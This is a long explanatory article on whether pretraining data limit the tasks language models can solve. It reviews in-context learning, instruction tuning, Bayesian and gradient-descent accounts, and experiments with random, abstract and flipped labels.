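# Does pretraining data limit what a language model can solve? Priors, in-context learning and later training

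## What is the claim, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text before it. Developers train the model in stages, and the first stage, pretraining, is by far the largest. During pretraining, the model predicts each token in a huge collection of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The collection usually includes a large share of web pages, along with textbooks, academic papers, computer code and machine-generated text, according to Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and any later training is called post-training.

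Adapting a pretrained model to a task takes far less data than pretraining it, as Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) note in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They cite earlier work in which 1,000 examples were enough to train a pretrained model to follow instructions well. We should therefore expect most of what a model can do to come from pretraining. The claim at issue is stronger than this. It is that the pretraining text limits which tasks a model can solve, and that later training to follow instructions does not take the model beyond that limit.

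### One film review, two kinds of model

Suppose a user wants a model to label a film review as positive or negative. The prompt, which is the text the user gives the model, is a single line: "The plot drags and the actors look bored." A base model continues the text, probably with another complaint, because complaints tend to follow such lines in reviews. If the user adds a question about the reviewer's opinion, the base model may answer it. It may also add a second question, as on a school worksheet.

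Pretraining teaches a model to produce plausible continuations, which may not be correct. Chan and colleagues point out that good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers to explain common mistakes. They found passages of flawed reasoning, presented as teaching material, in a public pretraining dataset. A base model given a multiple-choice question can therefore be consistent with its training when it continues with a wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong.

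If the prompt instead contains five reviews, each followed by its label, and then the review about the bored actors, the most probable next word is now a label, usually the right one. This is in-context learning, in which the model does a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. The standard terms come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3. In a few-shot test the prompt contains some examples (typically 10 to 100 in that paper), in a one-shot test it contains one, and in a zero-shot test it contains only a description of the task.

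Putting examples in the prompt can greatly improve a model's accuracy. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested a base model with 137 billion weights on SST-2, a standard test of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model got 51.0% right with no examples, about the same as guessing, and 92.3% with five.

Five labelled sentences cannot have taught the model English, or what boredom implies about a film. Its score of 51% without examples may partly reflect how such tests work. The usual method, as Wei and colleagues describe it, compares the probabilities that a model gives to the permitted labels and takes the higher one as its answer. If the model spreads its probability over many other ways of saying the same thing, the comparison between the two labels can come out almost at random. Brown and colleagues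 also concede that some zero-shot tests are unfair, since even a person might not know what form the answer should take. Base models do not always need examples, however. The same 137-billion-weight model scored 76.9% with none on IMDB, a set of longer film reviews.

Instruction tuning removes most of this dependence on examples. Wei and colleagues, who introduced the method, rewrote items from 62 existing datasets as plain-language requests, such as "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" They then trained the base model further on the mixture. Chan and colleagues explain that this training differs little from pretraining. The model still predicts the next token, but every item pairs an instruction with a good response, special markers show where each begins, and only the response tokens count towards the training signal. Because a good response always follows the response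 marker, the model learns that one is likely to come next. It now answers "negative" for the review about the bored actors, without any examples in the prompt.

Wei and colleagues kept every sentiment dataset out of the tuning mixture before testing on sentiment, to make sure that the model had not practised the task. The tuned model still scored 92.6% on SST-2 with no examples in the prompt, almost the same as its base model scored with five. The settings they report imply about 246 million tokens of tuning, roughly one for every ten thousand tokens of pretraining. So little text is unlikely to have taught the model to judge the sentiment of film reviews. It seems more likely that the model could already do this and that tuning taught it to respond to the request. Consistent with this explanation, when they trained on the same kinds of tasks without the instructions, the average score on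 four groups of held-out tasks fell from 55.2 to 37.3.

The match is less close elsewhere in the same results. On IMDB, the tuned model reached 94.1% without examples, while the base model reached only 83.3% with one. But the reviews are so long that only one example fit in the prompt, and that may not have been enough for the base model.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is a newer kind of post-training. A model attempts problems whose answers a program can verify, such as sums or pieces of code, and the training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. Developers sometimes apply it to a base model without instruction tuning first.

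The stages have also become harder to separate. Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. The contents list of *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of language models, places midtraining and an extension to longer texts before any fine-tuning. According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), midtraining data often include material already written as instructions. For coding models, the stage can run to hundreds of billions of tokens, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes it as a way to supply records of software agents at work, which ordinary pretraining text almost entirely lacks. Midtraining therefore complicates comparisons between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. If the "base" model has already seen thousands of instructions, the two will resemble each other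 because both were trained on instructions.

### Priors and solvable tasks

A prior is what a model treats as likely because of its pretraining, before it reads the prompt. A base model trained on many reviews assigns a higher probability to "bored" near "disappointing", and to a two-star rating after complaints. It learns these patterns without anyone labelling the reviews, and a few labelled examples may be enough to connect them to the words "positive" and "negative". One family of theories formalizes this by treating the examples as evidence about which task the text contains, as in Bayes's rule.

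Researchers have long asked whether that counts as "learning". Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from a prompt or recognised patterns from its training. Later writers have been less careful. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often use "in-context learning" for cases where a model seems to pick up a new task, although the original definition does not require that. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) states without qualification that models learn to solve new problems from demonstrations.

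In task recognition, the model uses the examples in the prompt only to identify a task it already knows, while in task learning it learns a new rule from them. Labelling reviews "positive" and "negative" could be pure recognition. If the labels were "Foo" and "Bar", the model would have to learn from the prompt at least which label goes with which opinion, though its knowledge of what a bad review sounds like could still come from pretraining.

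Here, a model solves a task if it scores clearly above the random baseline, the score that guessing would get. For two equally common labels the baseline is 50%, so the base model solved SST-2 with five examples but not with none. This definition is coarse, because on IMDB the base model with one example and the tuned model with none both count as solving the task, although the tuned model made about a third as many errors. The definition is adequate for studying whether models cross a boundary, but judging how useful tuning is requires the scores themselves.

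### The argument

The argument for a limit has four steps:

1. Base models solve tasks from examples in a prompt by extending priors from pretraining.
2. Instruction-tuned models, without examples, succeed and fail on much the same tasks as their base models do with examples.
3. An instruction-tuned model and its base model share the same pretraining data.
4. So the pretraining data limit what both can solve, and the instruction data add some influence of their own.

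*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025, revised October 2026) is the newest restatement of the claim. It calls the mechanism "context-directed extrapolation", meaning that the prompt directs the model to the relevant priors and the model extends them to the case at hand. Examples in the prompt direct a base model, whereas the request alone can direct an instruction-tuned model.

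They defend the first step partly as a default. Language models are machine-learning systems, and such systems work by extrapolating from their training data, so, they argue, one should assume the same here until there is evidence to the contrary. That puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who need not accept it. The second step is empirical, and much of its support comes from correlations across tasks, including those in an experiment with 90 instruction-tuned models. Such correlations could also arise because some tasks are harder than others, and two versions of one model would tend to do worse on the same ones.

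The third step is true almost by construction, since the tuned model is the base model plus some further training. But besides their data, the two models share the same design and number of weights. A model that is too small for a task will fail it before and after tuning, whatever the pretraining text contained. So the conclusion that the limit comes from the data depends heavily on the first step, because the comparison in the second step cannot establish it alone.

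Chan and colleagues raise a different objection. They argue that a base model is trained to produce plausible text, so its mistakes are not failed attempts at a right answer, and findings about base models do not necessarily apply to models trained to answer correctly. Few-shot prompts seem to address part of this objection, because after five correct labels, another correct label is the plausible continuation. It is less obvious that a few examples make it as clear that a long reasoning problem calls for a correct answer.

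Bonial and colleagues reject the view, often called "stochastic parrots", that language models only recall text they have memorised. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", the base model Llama 3 70B answered 12, applying the rule "add the numbers, then add one". They also cite an experiment with an invented phrase, "winking at pringles", whose meaning models could not have memorised. After reading one definition (to indulge in frivolity), the models interpreted the phrase correctly in new sentences.

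They deny that language models have a more demanding ability, which they define using a scale from educational theory. On this scale, "understanding" a class of things includes explaining it and sorting familiar items into it, while "applying" that knowledge means finding the pattern in new material where nobody has pointed it out. Their example is a linguist who works out the parts of speech of an unfamiliar language. They argue that language models reach the level of "understanding" but not "applying". They limit the thesis to models that work with text alone, which excludes agents and systems with access to tools. They would count it as evidence against the thesis if a model kept performing at the level of "applying" when the prompt had explicitly ruled out its priors.

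### Three meanings of "limit"

The fourth step contains the word "limit", and people can agree to the sentence while expecting quite different experimental results.

On the graded reading, a model gradually does better as its pretraining data become richer. It should label English film reviews more accurately than reviews in a language that is rare on the web. Wei and colleagues report a similar pattern in translation. Only about a tenth of their model's pretraining text was in languages other than English, and the tuned model scored 36.8 on a standard measure of overlap with human translations when translating from Romanian into English, but 16.7 in the other direction. This is suggestive at best, because scores for different target languages are not cleanly comparable and the model's method of splitting text into tokens was designed for English.

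The absolute reading is much stronger. It says that a model cannot do a task at all if the task is absent from its pretraining data. Formally, the model can solve only tasks within its pretraining support, the set of tasks that have more than zero probability under the data. For any other task, adding examples to the prompt should not raise the score above the random baseline. One clear counterexample would refute this reading, but it is hard to agree on what "absent" means. For example, if a collection contains a million restaurant reviews but no film reviews, it is unclear whether the task of labelling film reviews is absent. Similarly, the rule "add the numbers, then add one" may never have appeared as an exercise on the web, but addition certainly has. If defenders of the claim may break tasks into ever smaller parts, they can always find those parts somewhere in the data. A fair test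 therefore requires researchers to control what goes into the data and define beforehand what counts as the same task.

On the cost reading, an absent task is possible but expensive, and the model will need more examples or more training to reach a given score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues offer a way to put a number on such a price. They define the complexity of a task T at a score δ, for a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it has access to the model:

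C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The program P may contain a prompt, a set of training examples or a patch to the weights. Its length counts all of these in bits, which makes different ways of adapting a model comparable. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any program that works gives an upper bound. Some of these bounds are low: for some of the tasks tested, 151 kilobytes were enough to get strong performance out of a model. Getting the best scores from a pretrained model typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut the length by several orders of magnitude. The tasks were school mathematics, translation and following instructions, all of which are plentiful on the web. The results therefore show how short the program for a familiar task can become, and leave open how long it would have to be for an unfamiliar one.

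The graded reading is compatible with either of the others, but the absolute and cost readings contradict each other, and Bonial and colleagues do not settle on one. They predict unstable results where priors are "weak/ambiguous", which is a graded claim. But their statement that a model will hallucinate if the relevant data are not present sounds absolute. They also class "winking at pringles" as having no prior at all, although models could use the phrase after being given one definition. The most likely way to reconcile these remarks is that the phrase was new but the task, applying a definition to a sentence, was familiar. This again raises the question of how finely to divide tasks before calling one absent.

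## How could priors from pretraining produce in-context learning?

The argument's first step is that base models solve tasks in a prompt by extending their priors. This needs explaining, because ordinary web pages rarely list inputs and answers the way a few-shot prompt does, and nobody trains a base model specifically to use such lists. The most influential explanation is *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), which treats the examples as evidence about what kind of document the prompt is.

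### Examples as evidence about a hidden task

In their model, some process first picks a "concept" for each document, such as the pattern of a short biography, and the concept sets the probabilities of the words. Biographies tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The concept isn't stated in the text, but a network that has identified a biography will predict the next words better. Next-token training therefore pushes a network to learn how common each concept is and what text each one tends to produce.

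One example prompt states Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, and ends with "Marie Curie was". Real biographies don't jump between people like this, but the examples share a concept, which implies that the next word should be a nationality. GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

If we call the hidden concept a task, Bayes's rule gives its probability after the prompt, known as the posterior:

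P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(D | θ′) P(θ′)

Here θ is a task and D is the prompt, which consists of the labelled examples followed by the new input. P(θ) is the prior, the share of pretraining documents that come from task θ. P(D | θ) is the likelihood, the probability that task θ would produce this prompt. The sum runs over every possible task θ′, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

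To predict an answer y, the ideal predictor takes what each task would predict and averages, giving more weight to the more probable tasks:

P(y | D) = Σ P(y | D, θ) P(θ | D)

P(y | D, θ) is the probability of y if θ were the right task, and the sum runs over all θ.

Suppose the pretraining text contains two ways of labelling film reviews. Ordinary labelling has a prior of 0.999. Reversed labelling, in which complaints are labelled "positive" and praise "negative", has a prior of 0.001, perhaps because of some ironic forum threads. In both tasks, labels follow the task's rule nine times in ten. A complaint labelled "positive" then has probability 0.9 under the reversed task and 0.1 under the ordinary one, so each such example multiplies the odds of the reversed task by nine, starting from 1 to 999.

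| Reversed examples in the prompt | Probability of the reversed task | Probability that the next complaint gets "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Someone who saw only the model's top answer would see it stay the same for three examples and then switch at the fourth. The model would seem to have just learned a new rule, although the calculation only shifts weight between two rules that were available from the start.

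Surprisingly few examples are enough to overcome a low prior here. A task with a prior of one in a million overtakes the ordinary one after seven examples, and a task with a prior of one in a trillion does so after thirteen. Vaguer examples would make this slower. If each favoured the reversed task by only 1.1 to 1, the one-in-a-million task would need 145. But if the prior is exactly zero, the numerator is zero whatever the likelihood, so the posterior never rises. Even after a thousand reversed examples, the predictor would still label complaints "negative" and score far below random guessing.

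This is the formal basis for the absolute reading of the limit. The same formula supports the cost reading for every task whose prior is above zero, however small. The two readings differ only when the prior is exactly zero, which is very hard to establish because nobody can inspect a web-scale collection and tell a prior of one in a trillion from a prior of zero. Xie and colleagues also suggest that if concepts split into parts, such as content and arrangement, a model might handle a new pairing of familiar parts even when that pairing has a prior of zero.

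### When a prompt contains enough evidence

The jumps between examples in a few-shot prompt are unlike ordinary text, and they make the task harder to infer. Xie and colleagues proved that the ideal predictor still approaches the lowest possible error as the number of examples grows, provided that each example carries more information about the task than the jumps obscure. Longer examples help because they carry more information. The proof assumes that the prior covers the true task and that the model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly. It also assumes that each concept produces text through a hidden Markov model, a simple process in which an unseen state changes from step to step and emits words.

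They then trained small networks on synthetic text from five such concepts, about 10 million tokens in all. Accuracy rose with more examples and with longer ones. Examples did not improve accuracy when the pretraining text came from a single concept, or when the networks were tested on concepts outside the five.

A guarantee that requires infinitely many examples is of limited use for a prompt with five. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved one for finitely many examples. For any error margin ε and failure probability δ, the model's error comes within ε of the best achievable with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of examples that grows at most polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. The proof covers mixtures of tasks in general and allows for imperfect pretraining. It still requires every task to have a prior above some fixed positive number,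 and they leave tasks missing from pretraining as an open question.

Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in this setting is more about identifying a task than learning it. Their guarantee holds even when the labels in the prompt are randomly flipped, a prediction others have tested on real models. It holds because the inputs alone can identify the task, but this only works if different tasks come with clearly different text. Ordinary and reversed labelling use the same reviews and differ by one word per example, and in the worked example above this difference is too small to meet the theorem's conditions. So the guarantee is better suited to distinguishing sentiment labelling from translation than a rule from its reverse.

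### Why a trained network need not follow the formula exactly

Small transformers (the network design behind current language models) can closely match ideal Bayesian prediction. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained some on artificial sequences from a known family, so they could compute the ideal Bayesian predictor and compare the two. In one family, every token stood for a pair of symbols that evolved independently. They then scrambled the tokens so that the two symbols in each pair, as the network had learned to read them, no longer evolved independently. The Bayesian predictor gives such a source no prior probability, so its predictions carry a penalty however long the sequence is. In one setting, the theoretical lasting penalty was 2.237 bits per token, and the network's penalty after 1,024 tokens was 2.309 bits.

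This is a small-scale example of the strict limit. The researchers chose the family and drew new sequences from it throughout training. Language models differ from this setup in several ways.

The Bayesian predictor minimises the training loss, but a real network only gets near the minimum, and how near depends on its design. When Feder and Urbanke hid the pair structure, two-layer networks did slightly worse than a predictor that ignores the structure. Eight-layer networks with more training came close to the ideal. In one setting tested by Xie and colleagues, an LSTM, an older type of network, reached 95.8% accuracy from examples in the prompt, while the best transformer reached 84.7%, even though the LSTM's loss on held-out pretraining text was slightly worse. Both networks had trained on the same text, so the text alone did not determine how well they could use examples.

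A more important gap is that the formula gives the consequences of a zero prior but doesn't identify which tasks have one in a particular network. Training data contain a finite sample of tasks, and a predictor that matched this sample perfectly would give zero probability to every other task. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) explains that a network that generalises behaves as though its prior were the broader distribution behind the sample. A task can therefore be missing from the data and still have a positive prior in the network.

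There is also direct evidence that language models depart from Bayes's rule. If the order of examples carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it would make after drawing one more example from its own predictions. This is the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on obtaining expert priors from language models, reports that other researchers found violations of this property in large language models and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem of Xie and colleagues concerns an ideal predictor under specified assumptions and does not establish that arbitrary natural-language prompts trigger Bayesian inference. Feder and Urbanke expect the match to fail wherever pretraining data are not fresh draws from a stable family, and web text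 hardly fits that description.

The Bayesian account is therefore best treated as an approximation. It gives strong reason to expect that common tasks need fewer examples than rare ones. Its prediction about tasks absent from the pretraining data is much less secure, because it depends on the model giving those tasks a prior probability of exactly zero.

### What pretraining text contributes

If ordinary pages contain few worked examples, a network must acquire in-context learning from something else in them. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, propose that it comes from pairs of phrases that share a template. For example, a medical article may mention mortality rates "in 2015" and, some sentences later, infant mortality "in 2013". To find such pairs, they trained a small GPT-2 model for one step on earlier text from a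 page and measured how much more probable the end of a later phrase became. They then replaced the final token of the strongest matches with a random one and continued pretraining GPT-2 models on the altered text.

After training on text with the targeted damage, the models' margin over the random baseline on nine simple few-shot tasks was 51% smaller than after training on clean text. Damaging the same number of tokens at random reduced it by only 2%. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 128 examples, the largest model scored 62.4% after the targeted damage and 62.1% after the random damage. The targeted damage had therefore impaired the models' use of examples in the prompt, not their ability to do the tasks.

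In a further test, the researchers left exact repetitions intact and damaged only the other parallels. The margin on copying the input still fell by 82%, even though repetition is the most obvious practice for copying. This suggests that models learn a fairly general skill of continuing patterns from varied templates, which can help with tasks that the templates do not contain.

One weakness of the experiment is that the random tokens both remove patterns the model could learn from and train it to expect templates to break. The results therefore show that training on broken templates can undo in-context learning, but are weaker evidence that intact templates created it. The largest model also had only 1.6 billion weights, and the relative loss of in-context learning shrank from about 70% in the smallest model to 38% in the largest.

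Azizian and Hasan ask how the mix of tasks matters, and find a trade-off. They bound the error in selecting the right task after T items of context. The main term of the bound is proportional to

log(1 / π(θ*)) / T

where π(θ*) is the prior density of the true task θ*. The logarithm is the one that made rarity cheap in the film-review example. It favours priors with heavy tails, meaning those that leave a fair amount of probability for unusual tasks. Under a normal distribution, a task ten times as far from the centre has a term about a hundred times as large. Under a heavy-tailed distribution the term grows only with the logarithm of the distance. If the prior is zero, the error no longer vanishes as the context grows.

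Heavy tails are a drawback when there are few training tasks, because extreme tasks make a small sample less representative. Azizian and Hasan trained transformers to infer linear rules from examples and tested them on rules increasingly far from the centre of the training distribution. With unlimited training tasks, light-tailed training worked best close to the centre and heavy-tailed training worked best far from it. With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed advantage disappeared. Having few tasks did more harm when successive items depended more strongly on each other. In one test, cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when dependence was strong, but barely changed it when dependence was weak.

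They suggest that a long-tailed mix of text could similarly help language models with unusual tasks but make them generalise somewhat less well. But their experiments used only numerical sequences, and nobody knows how to measure how far a written task is from typical web text.

### The rival account: gradient descent inside the network

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, measures the error on some examples and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) argues that a transformer can update a small model represented inside it in an equivalent way, while its own weights stay fixed.

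Their basic case is a linear rule, y = Wx, with N examples in the prompt. Start with W = 0 and take one step of gradient descent on the squared error. The prediction for a new input x becomes

ŷ = (η / N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and output of example i, η is the learning rate (the size of the step), and xᵢ · x is a product that measures how similar the example is to the new input. The prediction is a sum of the known answers, weighted by similarity. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, can compute exactly this sum if one simplifies it slightly.

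Suppose the rule is "double the number", the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and η is 0.4. For the input 3, the formula gives 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct, without any step that selects "doubling" from a list of known rules.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single simplified attention layer on random linear rules, and after a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the ones they had constructed. Averaging the two sets of weights left the error unchanged. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent, and a variant of gradient descent with an extra correction described them well. Within this setting, the evidence is unusually direct because it covers the weights as well as the answers.

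These findings are hard to extend to language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that such experiments train a network only on sequences of examples, whereas in a language model in-context learning emerges from training on ordinary text. The construction would also require more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, to be zero, but the real matrices are much less sparse.

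Shen and colleagues also compared giving LLaMA-7B examples in a prompt with fine-tuning it on the same examples. The next tokens favoured by the two methods differed more than those favoured by two prompts with the same examples in a different order. On SST-2, the film-review test from the previous section, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 49% accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 75%. Fine-tuning all the weights is a crude stand-in for updating a small model hidden inside the network. The researchers got similar results when they updated only parts of single layers, but they could not try every possible part.

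They also object that standard gradient descent ignores the order of the examples, while language models are sensitive to it. The objection applies equally to a Bayesian predictor that treats the examples as interchangeable. Even in Xie and colleagues' synthetic experiments, reordering four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

Researchers disagree about the exact algorithm even for linear rules. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a faster method that also uses the curvature of the error. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the broader Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts as complementary, with Bayes's rule describing the best prediction and something like gradient descent as a possible way for a network to approximate it.

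Gradient descent avoids the multiplication by zero because its update doesn't depend on how often a rule appeared in the training data. But it still depends on pretraining. A transformer can run such a procedure only with particular weights, as *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) notes, and training has to find them. Training also sets the learning rate, η. If the doubling examples become 10 → 20 and 20 → 40, the same formula with the same η gives 6,000 for the input 30, even though the rule is still doubling. Von Oswald and colleagues saw errors rise quickly in this way when inputs went beyond the training range.

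For language, the features matter more. The inner model fits a simple rule to the features that earlier layers extract from the text. If these layers already represent a reviewer's disappointment, five examples may be enough to link it to the label "Foo". If pretraining never produced a feature for the distinction that the labels mark, a simple rule is unlikely to capture it. On this account, pretraining limits a model through the features and procedures it learns, so the model could solve a new task that uses familiar features.

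The linear experiments cannot show whether that is right. Von Oswald and colleagues drew their rules from a normal distribution, which gives every linear rule some probability, so a Bayesian predictor would also have succeeded. Telling the accounts apart requires testing models on rules that the training distribution excludes.

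## Do models learn a task from examples or recognise one they already know?

Keeping a rule out of the training data usually means training a new model, which is expensive. Many researchers have instead taken an existing model and changed the labels on the examples in its prompt. Wrong labels should produce wrong answers if the model learns the rule from the examples, but they should make little difference if it uses the examples only to recognise a familiar task.

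### Random labels

The best-known early result favoured recognition. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights on classification and multiple-choice questions from 26 datasets. Each prompt contained 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, GPT-J (6 billion weights) lost only about 10 points in classification and still did better than with no examples.

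Other changes to the prompt lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels directly from inputs. Prompts with only inputs or only labels did about as well as prompts with no examples. The examples seemed mainly to show the model what kind of text, labels and layout to expect, while the link between complaints and "negative" seemed to come from pretraining.

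Min and colleagues concluded that if learning a task means learning which inputs go with which labels, these models did not learn new tasks from prompts. They added that in-context learning may therefore fail on tasks where the model has not already learned how inputs and labels pair up. This is close to the limit stated in the argument's fourth step.

But random labels are a weak test of whether a model uses the labels it is given. In the film-review calculation in the previous section, one ordinary label and one reversed label cancel out, so a prompt with equal numbers of each leaves the prior unchanged. A model could therefore take full account of every label and still give the usual answers. Some drops were also much larger than the average. On a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. And several models scored barely above guessing on many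 datasets even with correct labels, so their scores had little room to fall.

### Separating recognition from learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to measure task recognition and task learning separately. They define pure task recognition as making the same prediction whether or not the prompt reveals which label belongs to which input. Random labels leave a model only this ability. To measure task learning, they used abstract labels, such as numbers or letters, with no obvious connection to the task. Even these can carry a bias (the models associated "0" with negative reviews), so the researchers drew a new pairing of abstract labels with the original ones for every test item.

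The table shows how each kind of model should answer a new complaint. It includes flipped labels, which other researchers have used.

| Labels in the prompt | A model that only recognises the task | A model that learns the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "negative" | "negative" |
| Random | "negative" | a guess |
| Abstract, with "B" for complaints | a guess | "B" |
| Flipped | "negative" | "positive" |

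Pan and colleagues ran the first three conditions on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA and OPT models. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model (350 million weights) scored about 10 points above chance after eight examples. Larger models and longer prompts improved on this only slightly. With abstract labels, the small models did poorly and barely improved with more examples, while the large models improved steadily. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-weight OPT model did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones.

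This explains much of the earlier result, because most of the experiments by Min and colleagues used models with 13 billion weights or fewer. Accuracy with abstract labels rose more slowly with model size when the task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, which is harder than judging sentiment.

High accuracy with abstract labels doesn't prove that a model learned the task from the examples, since it may have learned only new names for a distinction it already knew. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that some of what they measured as task learning could be an advanced form of recognition.

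### Flipped labels

Flipping the labels makes the examples contradict the model's prior. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) tested this on six tasks, with 16 examples per class, in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They graded answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would score 0%.

The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correctly labelled examples to 22.5% with flipped labels, so it followed the flipped examples most of the time. Small models mostly kept to their usual answers, and no GPT-3 model fell clearly below 50%. Small models also lost more accuracy than large ones when "foo" and "bar" replaced the ordinary labels. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports a similar effect of size for flipped labels in other model families, both with and without instruction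 tuning.

Instruction tuning seems to have made Google's PaLM better at learning new label names but less likely to use familiar words in the wrong sense. The tuned version, Flan-PaLM, was better than the base model at learning "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points at the smallest size. But when the examples had flipped labels, the base model followed them often enough that its accuracy fell as low as 31%, whereas Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance.

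That may not be true of instruction tuning in general, since text-davinci-002 belongs to a family that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the models' ability to follow flipped labels, although the training contained no flipped labels. Instruction tuning had probably made the models rely more on prior knowledge without removing their ability to use the labels in the examples.

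### Changes that accuracy does not reveal

A model can become much less sure of an answer without changing it. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) therefore looked at the probabilities models gave to each label. They tested LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with every number of examples from zero to the most that fit in the prompt.

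Random labels almost always lowered the probability of the right answer if the model did better than chance with correct labels, though accuracy often barely changed. Kossen and colleagues think that Min and colleagues missed the effect because they measured only accuracy, stopped at 16 examples, used mostly smaller models and included tasks on which the models performed close to chance. They also dispute the claim by Jerry Wei and colleagues that small models ignore flipped labels, because those models' probabilities do shift.

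The researchers then built a task that could not have been in the pretraining data. They took private messages between two of their own team and asked models to identify the writer. Every model but one did better than chance, and accuracy rose with more examples. No model could have known beforehand how these two people write, so recognition alone cannot explain the result. But the models may have relied on familiar features of style, such as punctuation or sentence length, and learned from the examples only which features went with which person.

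With flipped labels, the models learned to give the flipped answers more often than chance. But they remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and the difference levelled off before the prompt was full. An instruction saying that the labels were flipped helped at first, but not once the prompt contained many examples. Kossen and colleagues conclude that preferences from pretraining have a lasting effect that examples cannot overcome.

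This levelling-off is also hard to explain with the simple Bayesian account, in which enough examples should outweigh any positive prior. After equal numbers of ordinary and flipped examples, the models favoured whichever rule had come last. A Bayesian predictor might do this too if it expected documents to change subject partway through.

### New tasks from familiar parts

If models do more than choose from a fixed list of tasks, they may be combining tasks on the list. Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with Llama 2 in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary words, the largest model scored above 80% on average. When they kept the labels but applied a fixed recoding to the input text, it stayed near or below chance however many examples they added. The recoded task was barely learnable, since a simple classifier that counts tokens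 scored about 50% on the same examples, compared with 41% for guessing.

Li and colleagues treat the failure as evidence against the theory that models run a learning procedure such as gradient descent on the prompt. This seems too strong, because recoding the text would also destroy the features such a procedure might use. Under either explanation, the model needed text it could read.

Their own explanation is that the model does the unfamiliar task by combining two familiar steps, first judging the review as usual and then translating "positive" into the new word. They created 500 random translations and found that those the model learned more easily in isolation also tended to give better results in the full task, though the correlations were modest, between 0.34 and 0.42. Natural translations were easier than random ones. On a dataset with many categories, the model scored 95.8% when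 translating category names into synonyms and 59.8% when the new words were random.

Even an odd pairing of words may be made of familiar links. Li and colleagues got from "positive" to "tang" by going from synonym to synonym, and the model could still learn links of this kind with scores above 90%. But chains of synonyms can connect many pairs of words. If any chain counts as a composition of known tasks, it is hard to think of a relabelling that would refute the theory. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether "add the numbers, then add one" is absent from the web.

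A model can also get the right answer by copying. In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked inside eight models, with up to 40 billion weights, for signs that a model recognises a task. When one model read a list of countries and their capitals, "capital" ranked first among the words they decoded from one of its middle layers. This signal disappeared when they replaced the city names with "foo" and "bar".

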